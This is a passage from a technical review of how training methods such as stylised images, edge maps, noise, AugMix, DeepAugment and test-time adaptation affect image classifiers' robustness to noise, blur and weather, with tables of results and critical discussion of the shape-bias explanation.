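| Frost | 74.8 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
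| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| Contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Pixelation | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 75.0 |
| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| Detection on Pascal VOC (mAP) | 70.7 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 75.1 |

Joint training lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions and raised it slightly on the other two, zoom blur and brightness. None of the 15 was used in training. The error fell by about 14 points on each of the three noise types, almost 10 on snow, 4 on frost and 1.4 on fog. The whole weather group accounts for just under one point of the 7.4-point fall in mCE.

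Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised clean accuracy slightly above the standard network's but removed about 60% of the improvement in mCE. A developer has to choose between clean accuracy and robustness to corruption, although joint training without fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points.

The researchers tested detection on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects. They used each network as the backbone of Faster R-CNN, a common detector. They suggested that recognising global shape helps because the boxes follow the outlines of objects. But the network trained on SIN alone, which had a strong shape bias, gained nothing in detection. The two better networks had also received more training than the standard one, which could explain part of their advantage. The photographs were clean, so the test didn't measure how the detectors would perform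 in snow.

### The argument from shape to robustness

Geirhos and colleagues' explanation for the gain has four steps:

1. Ordinary ImageNet networks recognise objects mainly by local texture.
2. Noise, rain and snow easily distort local texture, but an object's shape stays relatively stable.
3. A network that recognises objects by shape should therefore lose less accuracy under these corruptions.
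4. Training on SIN makes a network recognise objects by shape, and this is why it becomes more robust.

They added that reliance on shape could also explain why people cope so well with distorted pictures.

Their other distortion tests gave the argument some support. The network trained on SIN alone was more accurate than the standard one under most of the distortions, including uniform noise and low contrast, and in many cases it came close to people's accuracy. This was remarkable because SIN contains none of the tested distortions, and the 2018 experiments by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues had found that training on one distortion often fails to help with another.

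The claim that ordinary networks rely on texture is now disputed, because Burgert and colleagues found that the networks depend more on local shape. The argument that shape bias explains the gain could still hold, since noise and snow obscure small parts of objects as well as their texture.

It is harder to claim that shape survives every corruption. Blur softens outlines, and elastic distortion bends them. Geirhos and colleagues found that SIN training made the network worse on blurred pictures. They suggested that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. Real fog can also erase the outline of a distant car, and snow on the ground can hide a pedestrian's feet.

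The evidence for the last step is also incomplete. The paper reports that shape bias rose from 22% to 81% in the network trained on SIN alone, but it gives no figure for the jointly trained network, which was the most robust. Attributing that network's gain to shape would require at least this figure.

The network trained on SIN alone had a strong shape bias, but its mCE was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's. This seems to refute the argument, but the network was also 16 points less accurate on clean photographs, and the mCE does not separate that weakness from the effect of corruption. The next table separates them for two corruptions, using AlexNet's error rates to convert the corruption errors back into percentages of misclassified images.

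| Training | Clean error | Error in snow | Added by snow | Error when brightened | Added by brightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 67.5 | 43.6 | 32.0 | 8.1 |
| SIN alone | 39.8 | 62.3 | 22.5 | 44.6 | 4.8 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 25.4 | 59.0 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 7.3 |

Snow added about half as much error for the network trained on SIN alone as for the standard network. Part of that difference is because the SIN network was less accurate on clean pictures, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. But it kept 63% of its clean accuracy in snow, compared with 43% for the standard network, so it was still more robust to snow. Its poor brightness score comes almost entirely from its errors on clean pictures.

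These figures neither refute nor confirm the argument, because stylisation varies colour, contrast and fine detail as well as changing which cue a network prefers. A network that has to recognise a lemur in thousands of painting styles may learn to ignore such changes in general, whatever cue it uses. In that case, SIN is a strong form of data augmentation, and the shape bias is a side effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers needed a way to increase shape bias without stylisation, in networks with the same clean accuracy.

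### Shape without stylisation

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues trained networks on edge maps in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). An edge detector, itself a convolutional network, turned each photograph into white lines on a black background. This keeps an object's contours and removes its texture and colour. If robustness comes from relying on shape, training on edge maps should improve it at least as much as training on stylised photographs.

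The experiments trained ResNet-18 networks on about 25,800 pictures from 20 ImageNet classes and tested them on 1,000 others. Most of the networks trained in two stages, first on one kind of altered picture and then on a mixture of those pictures and ordinary photographs. The second stage brought all the networks to about 87% accuracy on clean images, so their scores on corrupted images are comparable.

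Besides plain edge maps, Mummadi and colleagues tried edge maps in the style of paintings, edge maps in the first stage with stylised photographs in the second, and an equal blend of stylised edge maps and the original photographs. The blend restores some of the natural texture.

To strengthen the shape bias further, they also randomised the style inside the network while it trained on ordinary photographs:

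$$\hat{X}_i=\hat{\sigma}_i\,\frac{X_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+\hat{\mu}_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the output of filter $i$, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. This is the AdaIN formula with the painting's values replaced by random numbers, $\hat{\sigma}_i$ between 0.1 and 1 and $\hat{\mu}_i$ between −1 and 1. Together with edge-map training, this randomisation raised the number of shape answers from 155 to 193 on 400 cue-conflict pictures.

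The main comparison used the 100 cue-conflict pictures whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 classes. The table also gives accuracy averaged over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and five severities. The fourth column gives the shape bias, calculated from the two counts with Geirhos and colleagues' formula.

| Altered training pictures | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
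|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0 |

The network trained on edge maps named the shape four times as often as the ordinary network, but was almost 3 points less accurate on corrupted images. Adding painting styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by 10 points. The network trained on the blend was the most robust, and only the ordinary network named the shape less often.

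Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They ranked the networks by how many shapes each identified, which puts the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylised photographs. The original ratio reverses that order, because the edge-map network also identified more textures. The conclusion holds on either measure. Training on edge maps raised both the count and the ratio compared with ordinary training, but lowered robustness. The network trained on the blend scored lower on both measures than the one trained on stylised photographs, yet was slightly more robust. Across the six networks, the rank correlation with accuracy on corrupted images is −0.14 for the count and 0.26 for the ratio, and neither is distinguishable from zero with so few networks.

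Another of their experiments suggests that the paintings aren't essential. The networks became almost as robust when the styles came from other photographs in the same dataset. They also varied the proportions of the blend and found that accuracy on corrupted images fell when either the stylised edge maps or the photographs dominated. Their explanation is that training works best on pictures that vary widely in appearance but still resemble natural photographs. Edge maps vary little and look nothing like photographs.

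The researchers repeated parts of the study with 200 classes, with batch normalisation, and with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. In every repeat, training on edge maps and then stylised photographs produced more shape answers than training on stylised photographs alone, but accuracy on corrupted images was 2.6 to 5.9 points lower. The comparison between plain edge maps and stylised photographs was less consistent. With batch normalisation and with MobileNetV2, edge maps produced both fewer shape answers and lower robustness, so those two cases do not show whether shape bias explains the gain.

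A defender of the shape argument could reasonably object that edge maps teach a poor kind of shape recognition. Noise creates many small false edges, so a network that looks for thin, sharp lines could be especially vulnerable to it. A network that recognised the overall form of a pedestrian might do better. The cue-conflict test can't settle this, because Kim and colleagues found that a network's shape bias can rise while its ability to recognise shapes falls. Mummadi and colleagues' results refute the claim that a higher shape bias is enough for robustness, but they leave open whether a better ability to recognise shapes would help.

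Mummadi and colleagues also asked whether ordinary networks lack robust features or have them but make little use of them. They took networks trained on photographs, froze the convolutional filters, and retrained only the scale and offset in the normalisation layers, using labelled pictures with one type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 67% to 81% on frosted images and from 43% to 77% under Gaussian blur. When they did the same with stylised pictures, shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400.

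The networks were tested on the same corruption they were trained on, so these scores are not evidence of robustness to unfamiliar conditions. The scores do show that the existing filters extract enough information to recognise many corrupted objects. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks with a texture bias still contain a lot of information about shape, and the earlier evidence that corruption disrupts the normalisation inside a network. Robust training may work partly by changing how heavily a network weights features it already has.

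### Shape bias and robustness across many networks

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a relationship in a much larger group of networks, consisting of 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained. The methods included ordinary training, several kinds of data augmentation, stylised images, adversarial training and training without labels. Using one architecture prevents architectural differences from producing a false correlation, a problem they see in earlier studies.

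They measured robustness as the average accuracy on ImageNet-C (including its four extra corruptions), ImageNet-C-bar, and ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that are hard for networks to classify. They also tested the networks on ordinary photographs, sketches and other artistic versions of objects, and adversarial attacks.

Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated with accuracy on sketches and artistic pictures, but not with robustness. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy first rose with shape bias and then fell. Across all 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Only networks with a strong texture bias did notably well on ImageNet-A.

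The study also separates shape bias from the use of coarse detail, which researchers often treat as the same thing. Gavrikov and Keuper filtered out fine detail at several strengths and calculated how much of its clean accuracy each network kept. The standard ResNet-50, with a shape bias of 21%, kept 63%, while the one trained on SIN, with a shape bias of 81%, kept only 56%. SIN training evidently did not teach the network to recognise blurry outlines, which agrees with its poor scores under defocus and zoom blur. Across the whole group, networks that could use some fine detail usually did better on corrupted images than those that could use none.

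A network can also become more robust without a higher shape bias. A ResNet-50 trained with 100 million extra images did better than the standard network in most tests, but had the same shape bias of 21%.

This is weaker evidence about causes than Mummadi and colleagues' experiment, because the training methods changed many things besides shape bias. The comparison also uses accuracy on corrupted images, not the accuracy lost to corruption. The shape-biased networks tended to be less accurate on clean images, so this measure could hide a real advantage in keeping their accuracy, as mCE did for the network trained on SIN alone.

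Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each with one of 39 kinds of altered image. They tested the networks on five sets of images with a changed style, such as sketches or silhouettes, and twelve sets with noise, blur and other digital damage. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the style sets and worse on the damaged ones.

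Part of the improvement on the style sets comes from an overlap between the two measures. Golpayegani and colleagues calculated shape bias from the cue-conflict pictures, which are also one of the five style sets, so a network that names more shapes scores higher on both. This overlap does not affect the decline on damaged pictures, but that decline comes from a curve fitted to widely differing training methods, which does not establish that shape bias caused it.

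Some of the simplest alterations helped on both clean and damaged images. Stretching and squeezing parts of the training images along a grid raised clean accuracy from 89.1% to 94.9% and accuracy on the damaged sets from 43.0% to 48.7%. The network became more accurate overall, but damage still lowered its accuracy by about 46 points. An elastic, wavy distortion lowered average accuracy on the 17 sets by 3.5 points, so the wrong kind of variation in training images can make a network less robust.

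### When shape is the better cue

The shape argument may hold for some corruptions but not others. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) compared two ResNet-50s on 64 classes of animals and 64 of man-made objects. They trained one with about half its pictures replaced by edge maps or similar pictures that emphasise contours, and the other with about half replaced by pictures cut into shuffled patches, which preserves texture but destroys overall shape. The table gives accuracy in percent.

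| | Trained towards shape | Trained towards texture |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 45.6 | 41.3 |
| Noise (average of three) | 30.0 | 20.1 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 |
| Frost | 46.4 | 33.9 |
| Fog | 54.6 | 43.6 |
| Defocus blur | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 37.2 | 39.9 |
| Motion blur | 45.1 | 46.1 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 |

The network trained towards shape did clearly better under noise and bad weather, as expected from Geirhos and colleagues' argument. The other network did better under every type of blur and under elastic distortion. Qiu and colleagues explain that these corruptions damage contours more than texture. These results are the best support for a limited version of the argument, that shape helps when a corruption leaves it intact.

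The comparison has no third network trained only on ordinary photographs, so the differences could arise because edge maps helped, because shuffled patches did harm, or both. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that blurred and bent images may resemble the pictures used to train the network towards texture, which would give that network an advantage unrelated to the cue it uses.

A second comparison in the same paper makes the weather result less certain. It tested one network trained on pictures with altered colours, to encourage it to use shape, and another trained on pictures with altered positions and angles, to encourage it to use texture. Both used AugMix, a method that mixes several random alterations. The first network's lead in snow shrank to 2 points, 47.6% against 45.5%, and in fog it was 2 points behind. A network trained with both kinds of alteration had the best average, 61.5%, compared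 with 58.1% and 55.4% for the other two, so more variety helped more than favouring one cue.

The best cue also depends on the object. Qiu and colleagues trained separate networks on pictures containing only shape or only texture, and tested them on corrupted pictures. Shape gave higher accuracy for man-made objects (34%, against 19% for texture), while texture gave slightly higher accuracy for animals (28%, against 25% for shape). Cars and traffic signs are man-made, so shape may be especially useful for recognising them. The experiment did not test pedestrians. Their clothing varies too much for a single texture to identify them, but their outlines also change as they move.

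### Newer methods that promote shape

Researchers have continued to develop methods meant to make networks use shape, but greater shape bias and greater robustness to corruption are separate results, and some papers measure only one. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) increases shape bias by limiting how many of a network's internal outputs can be active. The paper uses "robustness" to mean resistance to misleading textures in cue-conflict pictures, so its robustness result doesn't show that the network copes with noise or snow.

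*Shift from texture bias to shape bias* (2023) describes a method that generates extra training pictures with deformed edges, so that the network sees more varied shapes. The paper reports greater robustness than competing methods under "various perturbation noises", which supports shape-promoting training as a practical technique. But because the method also adds varied pictures, the gain could come from either shape bias or the added variety, as with SIN.

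Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried to promote shape by changing what a network minimises during training. One of their two methods compares a layer's outputs for an image with its outputs for a blurred copy:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(a(x),a(x')\big)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, $x$ is the input to the layer, $x'$ is the same input without its fine detail, $a$ is the layer's output and MSE is the mean squared difference. The factor $\lambda$ was 0.2. Training lowers this total by making the first three layers respond to both versions in the same way. Ranabhat and colleagues expected this to favour shape because they assumed that shape consists mostly of coarse detail.

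Their other method, supervised contrastive learning, makes a network's internal description of an image similar for pictures of the same class and different for pictures of other classes. If $f_i$ is the description of image $i$ as a list of numbers, the added error is

$$L_{\text{con}}=\sum_i\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{f_i\cdot f_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{f_i\cdot f_a/\tau}}$$

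where $P(i)$ contains the other images of the same class in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches count. The product $f_i\cdot f_p$ is large when two descriptions are similar. Cats differ in colour but have similar faces, so the researchers hoped that the network would learn the form that cats have in common. They point out that it could also learn a background that often appears with a class.

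They tested both methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. They also tested push-pull, an unrelated method that changes the convolution itself to imitate biological vision. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Ordinary | Blurred-copy method | Contrastive method | Push-pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| All 19 corruptions | 68.3 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| Noise (average of four) | 51.5 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 65.5 |
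| Blur (average of five) | 70.9 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| Snow | 74.1 | 75.2 | 75.1 | 72.3 |
| Frost | 71.5 | 74.6 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| Fog | 70.8 | 68.8 | 71.4 | 64.9 |

The gains on corrupted images were only 0.3 and 0.8 points. The contrastive method raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points, so that network lost slightly more accuracy under corruption than the ordinary one did. The blurred-copy method helped with blur and frost but reduced accuracy in fog, much as the low-pass filter did in Yin and colleagues' experiments. It also lowered average accuracy on noise, mainly because accuracy on impulse noise fell from 53% to 46%.

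Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias and left this to future work, so their results don't show that shape bias caused even the small gains. Results on the small images of CIFAR-10-C are also weak evidence of how a network would perform on images from a car's camera.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, propose a change that needs much less computation. They use dilation to spread apart the positions in each max-pooling window, so its nine values cover a 5×5 area instead of the usual 3×3. Later layers can then combine information from a wider region, which Sawada and colleagues expect to favour global shape. They applied this to ResNeXt-50, kept all the convolutional weights fixed, and trained only the final classification layer for each new task.

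The effect varied widely across six small sets of clean pictures. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs and from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes. It fell by about 1 point on sketches, 2 on cartoon faces, 4 on textures and 13 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift from texture towards shape, and recommend the method only for datasets where shape matters more. However, they did not test the network on cue-conflict pictures. The wider window could instead have disrupted filters trained with the narrower one, which would do most harm where small details matter, as in telling dog breeds apart.

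The improvement on traffic signs is relevant to driving, but it comes from fewer than a thousand pictures. Sawada and colleagues did not add noise, blur or weather to any of the datasets, so the wider window is still untested as a way to help a car recognise a sign through falling snow.

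## Other ways to make networks robust

If stylised training works mainly by varying the pictures a network learns from, simpler kinds of variation might work as well. Researchers have tried adding noise, combining several small alterations, and distorting pictures with other neural networks. They have also adjusted trained networks to the conditions they are used in, and trained larger networks on far more photographs. Many of these methods beat stylised training on ImageNet-C. They differ in how much they help with unfamiliar corruptions and in how much extra computation a car would have to do while driving.

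### Training with noise

In 2018, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues found that a network trained on one kind of noise could still fail on another. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that those experiments used far stronger noise than their own. They continued training an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half the pictures in each batch, and repeated this with different noise strengths. The best noise had a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

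They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise designed to do as much harm as possible. A small second network, the generator, turns random numbers into noise $\delta$, and the two networks train against each other:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $L$ is its error on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $p_\phi$ is the distribution of noise from a generator with weights $\phi$. Training the generator raises the error, and training the classifier lowers it. Every noise pattern has the same overall size, so the generator cannot raise the error just by making the noise stronger. An ordinary adversarial attack calculates a new pattern for each image, whereas this generator has no access to the image.

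As the noise generator changes, the classifier can lose its robustness to earlier noise. Rusak and colleagues therefore left half the pictures in each batch clean, added noise from the current generator to 30%, and added noise from earlier versions to the other 20%. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower.

The basic generator produces noise at each pixel independently of its neighbours. Another version produces clumps of noise up to 3 pixels wide, which look a little like snow. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent.

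| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Without the three noise types | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 33 | 46 |
| Stylised and ordinary photographs | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 41 | 47 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 35 | 44 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 36 | 44 |
| Adversarial noise, clumps | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 39 | 44 |
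| Adversarial noise, clumps, and stylised photographs | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 | 48 | 55 |

Gaussian noise training raised accuracy by 10 points, but more than 6 of those points came from the benchmark's three noise corruptions. On the other twelve, the average gain was just under 5 points. Rusak and colleagues write that this training beat stylised training on almost all the other corruptions too, but their detailed results show it ahead on six of the twelve, tied on one and behind on five, including snow and fog.

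Noise training slightly reduced accuracy in fog, which fits the trade-off between fine and coarse detail that Yin and colleagues found. Clumped noise helped with snow more than independent noise did, probably because snowflakes also cover neighbouring pixels. Adding stylised photographs gave the best results in both kinds of weather but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 points.

Rusak and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained against ordinary adversarial attacks. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 29.1%, 10 points below the standard network's. In fog, its accuracy was 6%, compared with 46% for the standard network. It was also about 15 points less accurate on clean photographs, which cannot explain the 40-point gap in fog. Adversarial training can therefore greatly reduce accuracy in some weather, contrary to Laugros and colleagues' conclusion that robustness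 to adversarial attacks and robustness to common corruptions are independent.

### Mixing simple alterations

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, vary the training pictures with everyday operations such as rotating, shifting and reducing the number of colour levels. They left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast or brightness, and used no noise or blur. AugMix alters a picture in four steps:

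1. It makes three copies of the picture and applies a random chain of one to three operations to each.
2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends the three copies according to these weights.
4. It blends the result with the original picture, again in random proportions.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the original and 160, 100 and 60 in the three altered copies. Blending the copies with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 122. Mixing 40% of the original with 60% of that blend gives about 113. A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, but blending keeps the result close to the original while still producing varied pictures.

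AugMix also changes what the network minimises. It makes two altered versions of each picture and penalises the network if its probabilities for the original, $p$, and for the two versions, $p'$ and $p''$, disagree:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p''\,\|\,M)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the average of the three sets of probabilities, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/M_k)$ measures how far one set is from that average. The added term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero only if all three agree. If a network with two classes gives "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for the three pictures, the divergence is 0.19.

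Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and raised its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6%. Their standard network had a worse mCE than the usual 76.7. Schneider and colleagues compared AugMix with a standard network that had the usual mCE and reported 65.3 for AugMix, so the improvement is 11 to 12 points in both comparisons.

They also tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10-C, where the network's ordinary error was 26.9%. Applying one random chain of operations to each picture lowered the error to 17.0%, blending several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from random variety, which agrees with Mummadi and colleagues' explanation of stylised training.

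Two other AugMix results matter for later stages of a driving system. On ImageNet-P's snow sequences, AugMix reduced the flip rate from 66 to 38, so the network's answers were much steadier from frame to frame. It also made the network better calibrated. A well-calibrated network is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. On CIFAR-10-C, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 23 to 8.5 percentage points, averaged over four network designs. This would help planning software decide whether to trust a detection.

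DeepAugment alters training pictures by changing a neural network's internal description of them, which produces distortions that are hard to achieve with ordinary image editing. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), it lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4 and slightly raised clean accuracy, to 76.7%. Combining it with AugMix gave an mCE of 53.6 and a clean accuracy of 75.8%. The combination also lowered the corruption error to 58 in snow and 54 in fog, a clear improvement in both that noise training did not achieve.

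DeepAugment is complex, and *PRIME* (2021) describes it as difficult to understand and to apply during training. PRIME instead mixes the results of a few simple but very different image transformations. Its experiments indicate that the basic operations must be diverse and that those in AugMix are not diverse enough. They also confirm that mixing matters. *PRIME* reports better results than other methods used on their own.

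### Why similar corruptions matter

None of these methods trains directly on all of ImageNet-C's corruptions, but some of the training pictures may look like them. For example, AugMix can overlay shifted copies of a picture, which looks like motion blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) measured how much such similarities contribute to the scores.

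They used a trained network to compare alterations. For an alteration $t$, they calculated $f(t)$, the average change in the outputs of the network's last hidden layer when they applied $t$ to a set of images. The distance between a training method and a test corruption $c$ is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces. The expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. The distance is small if even one sampled alteration comes close to the corruption.

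The minimum is appropriate because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low unless almost none of the training pictures contained impulse noise. A driving network might likewise need snow in only a small share of its training pictures, if that snow resembles the snow on the road.

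They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test the methods on less similar corruptions. They wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that were furthest from those in ImageNet-C. The ten include sparkles, a checkerboard and concentric waves, and none simulates weather. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in percent. The last column shows how much of each method's improvement over ordinary training remained on the new corruptions.

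| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylised photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

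Every method helped less on the new corruptions. Adding noise in patches worked about as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C but was almost useless on ImageNet-C-bar. The methods that alter images in more varied ways kept more than half of their gain, except for stylised training. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylised training helps mostly with fine detail, which fewer of the new corruptions affect.

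These averages also depend on which corruptions the benchmark contains. Without the checkerboard and a noise that scatters dark pixels, AutoAugment's error is 57.3%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. DeepAugment with AugMix still beats ordinary training by nearly 8 points, but it lowered the error on inverse sparkles by only about 2 points, compared with 31 on waves of a single frequency. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that a network with a good average will handle an untested condition such as glare.

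The gains can disappear if the objects are unusual. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested networks on synthetic objects made by image-generating programs. Stylised training, AugMix, adversarial noise and DeepAugment all lowered the mCE, but none clearly improved accuracy on the synthetic objects. DeepAugment lowered one network's mCE by 11 points, but the network's accuracy on these objects fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. Training for snow may not help a car recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume.

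### Adapting a network while it is in use

Training-time methods require the developer to anticipate roughly what conditions the network will encounter. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the network using unlabelled images from the new conditions. For example, Schneider and colleagues recalculate the batch normalisation values from such images.

To reach ResNet-50's mCE of 62.2, they used all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. A car cannot wait for so many, and values from only a few images are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore combined the new values with the stored ones:

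$$\bar\mu=\frac{N\mu_s+n\,\mu_t}{N+n},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N\sigma_s^2+n\,\sigma_t^2}{N+n}$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are computed from $n$ new images, and $N$ sets the weight of the stored values. Suppose a filter has a stored mean of 10, fog lowers the true mean to 2.5, and $N$ is 16. The combined mean is 9.6 after one foggy image, 7.5 after eight, and 4.0 after 64.

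Adapting to even a single image lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4. The table shows the effect of adaptation on networks trained in different ways. The networks in the last column adapted to thousands of images.

| Network and training | mCE without adaptation | With 8 images | With thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50, stylised photographs | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
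| ResNet-50, adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

Adaptation can therefore also help networks that have already had robust training. The most robust networks gain less from it, probably because their training has already reduced part of the mismatch. Networks trained with AugMix are an exception, gaining almost as much as ordinarily trained ones.

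Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and change some of the network's weights. Their method lowers the entropy of the predictions:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy measures uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes have an entropy of 1.03, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. Calculating it requires no labels. Confident predictions are more often correct, so the method tries to make the network more accurate by making it more confident.

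Tent calculates new means and variances from each batch and makes its predictions. It then adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ in every normalisation layer to lower the average entropy of those predictions. These scales and offsets make up less than 1% of the network's weights. The adjustment takes effect with the next batch.

With batches of 64 images, Tent reached an average error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for new means and variances alone and 50.2% for adversarial noise training. (These are plain error rates, not mCEs.) On the strongest corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the new means and variances brought most of the benefit, lowering the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent lowered it to 14.3%.

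### What can go wrong with adaptation on the road

Minimising entropy can make a network more confident without making it more accurate. The easiest way to minimise the entropy of a single prediction is to give the most probable class a probability of 1, whether or not it is correct. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk, but do not remove it, by adjusting shared weights to many images at once. When they adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. If a network mistakes most pedestrians in heavy snow for posts, the same process could make it more confident in that mistake.

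Such mistakes can also accumulate over long use, because each adjustment builds on the last. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, warns of this and reports that adapting to images with very uncertain predictions can reduce accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two remedies. EATA skips images whose predictions have entropy above a threshold. SAR looks for weights at which small changes hardly affect the entropy. In bad weather, however, EATA's threshold could exclude many of the images to which the network most needs to adapt.

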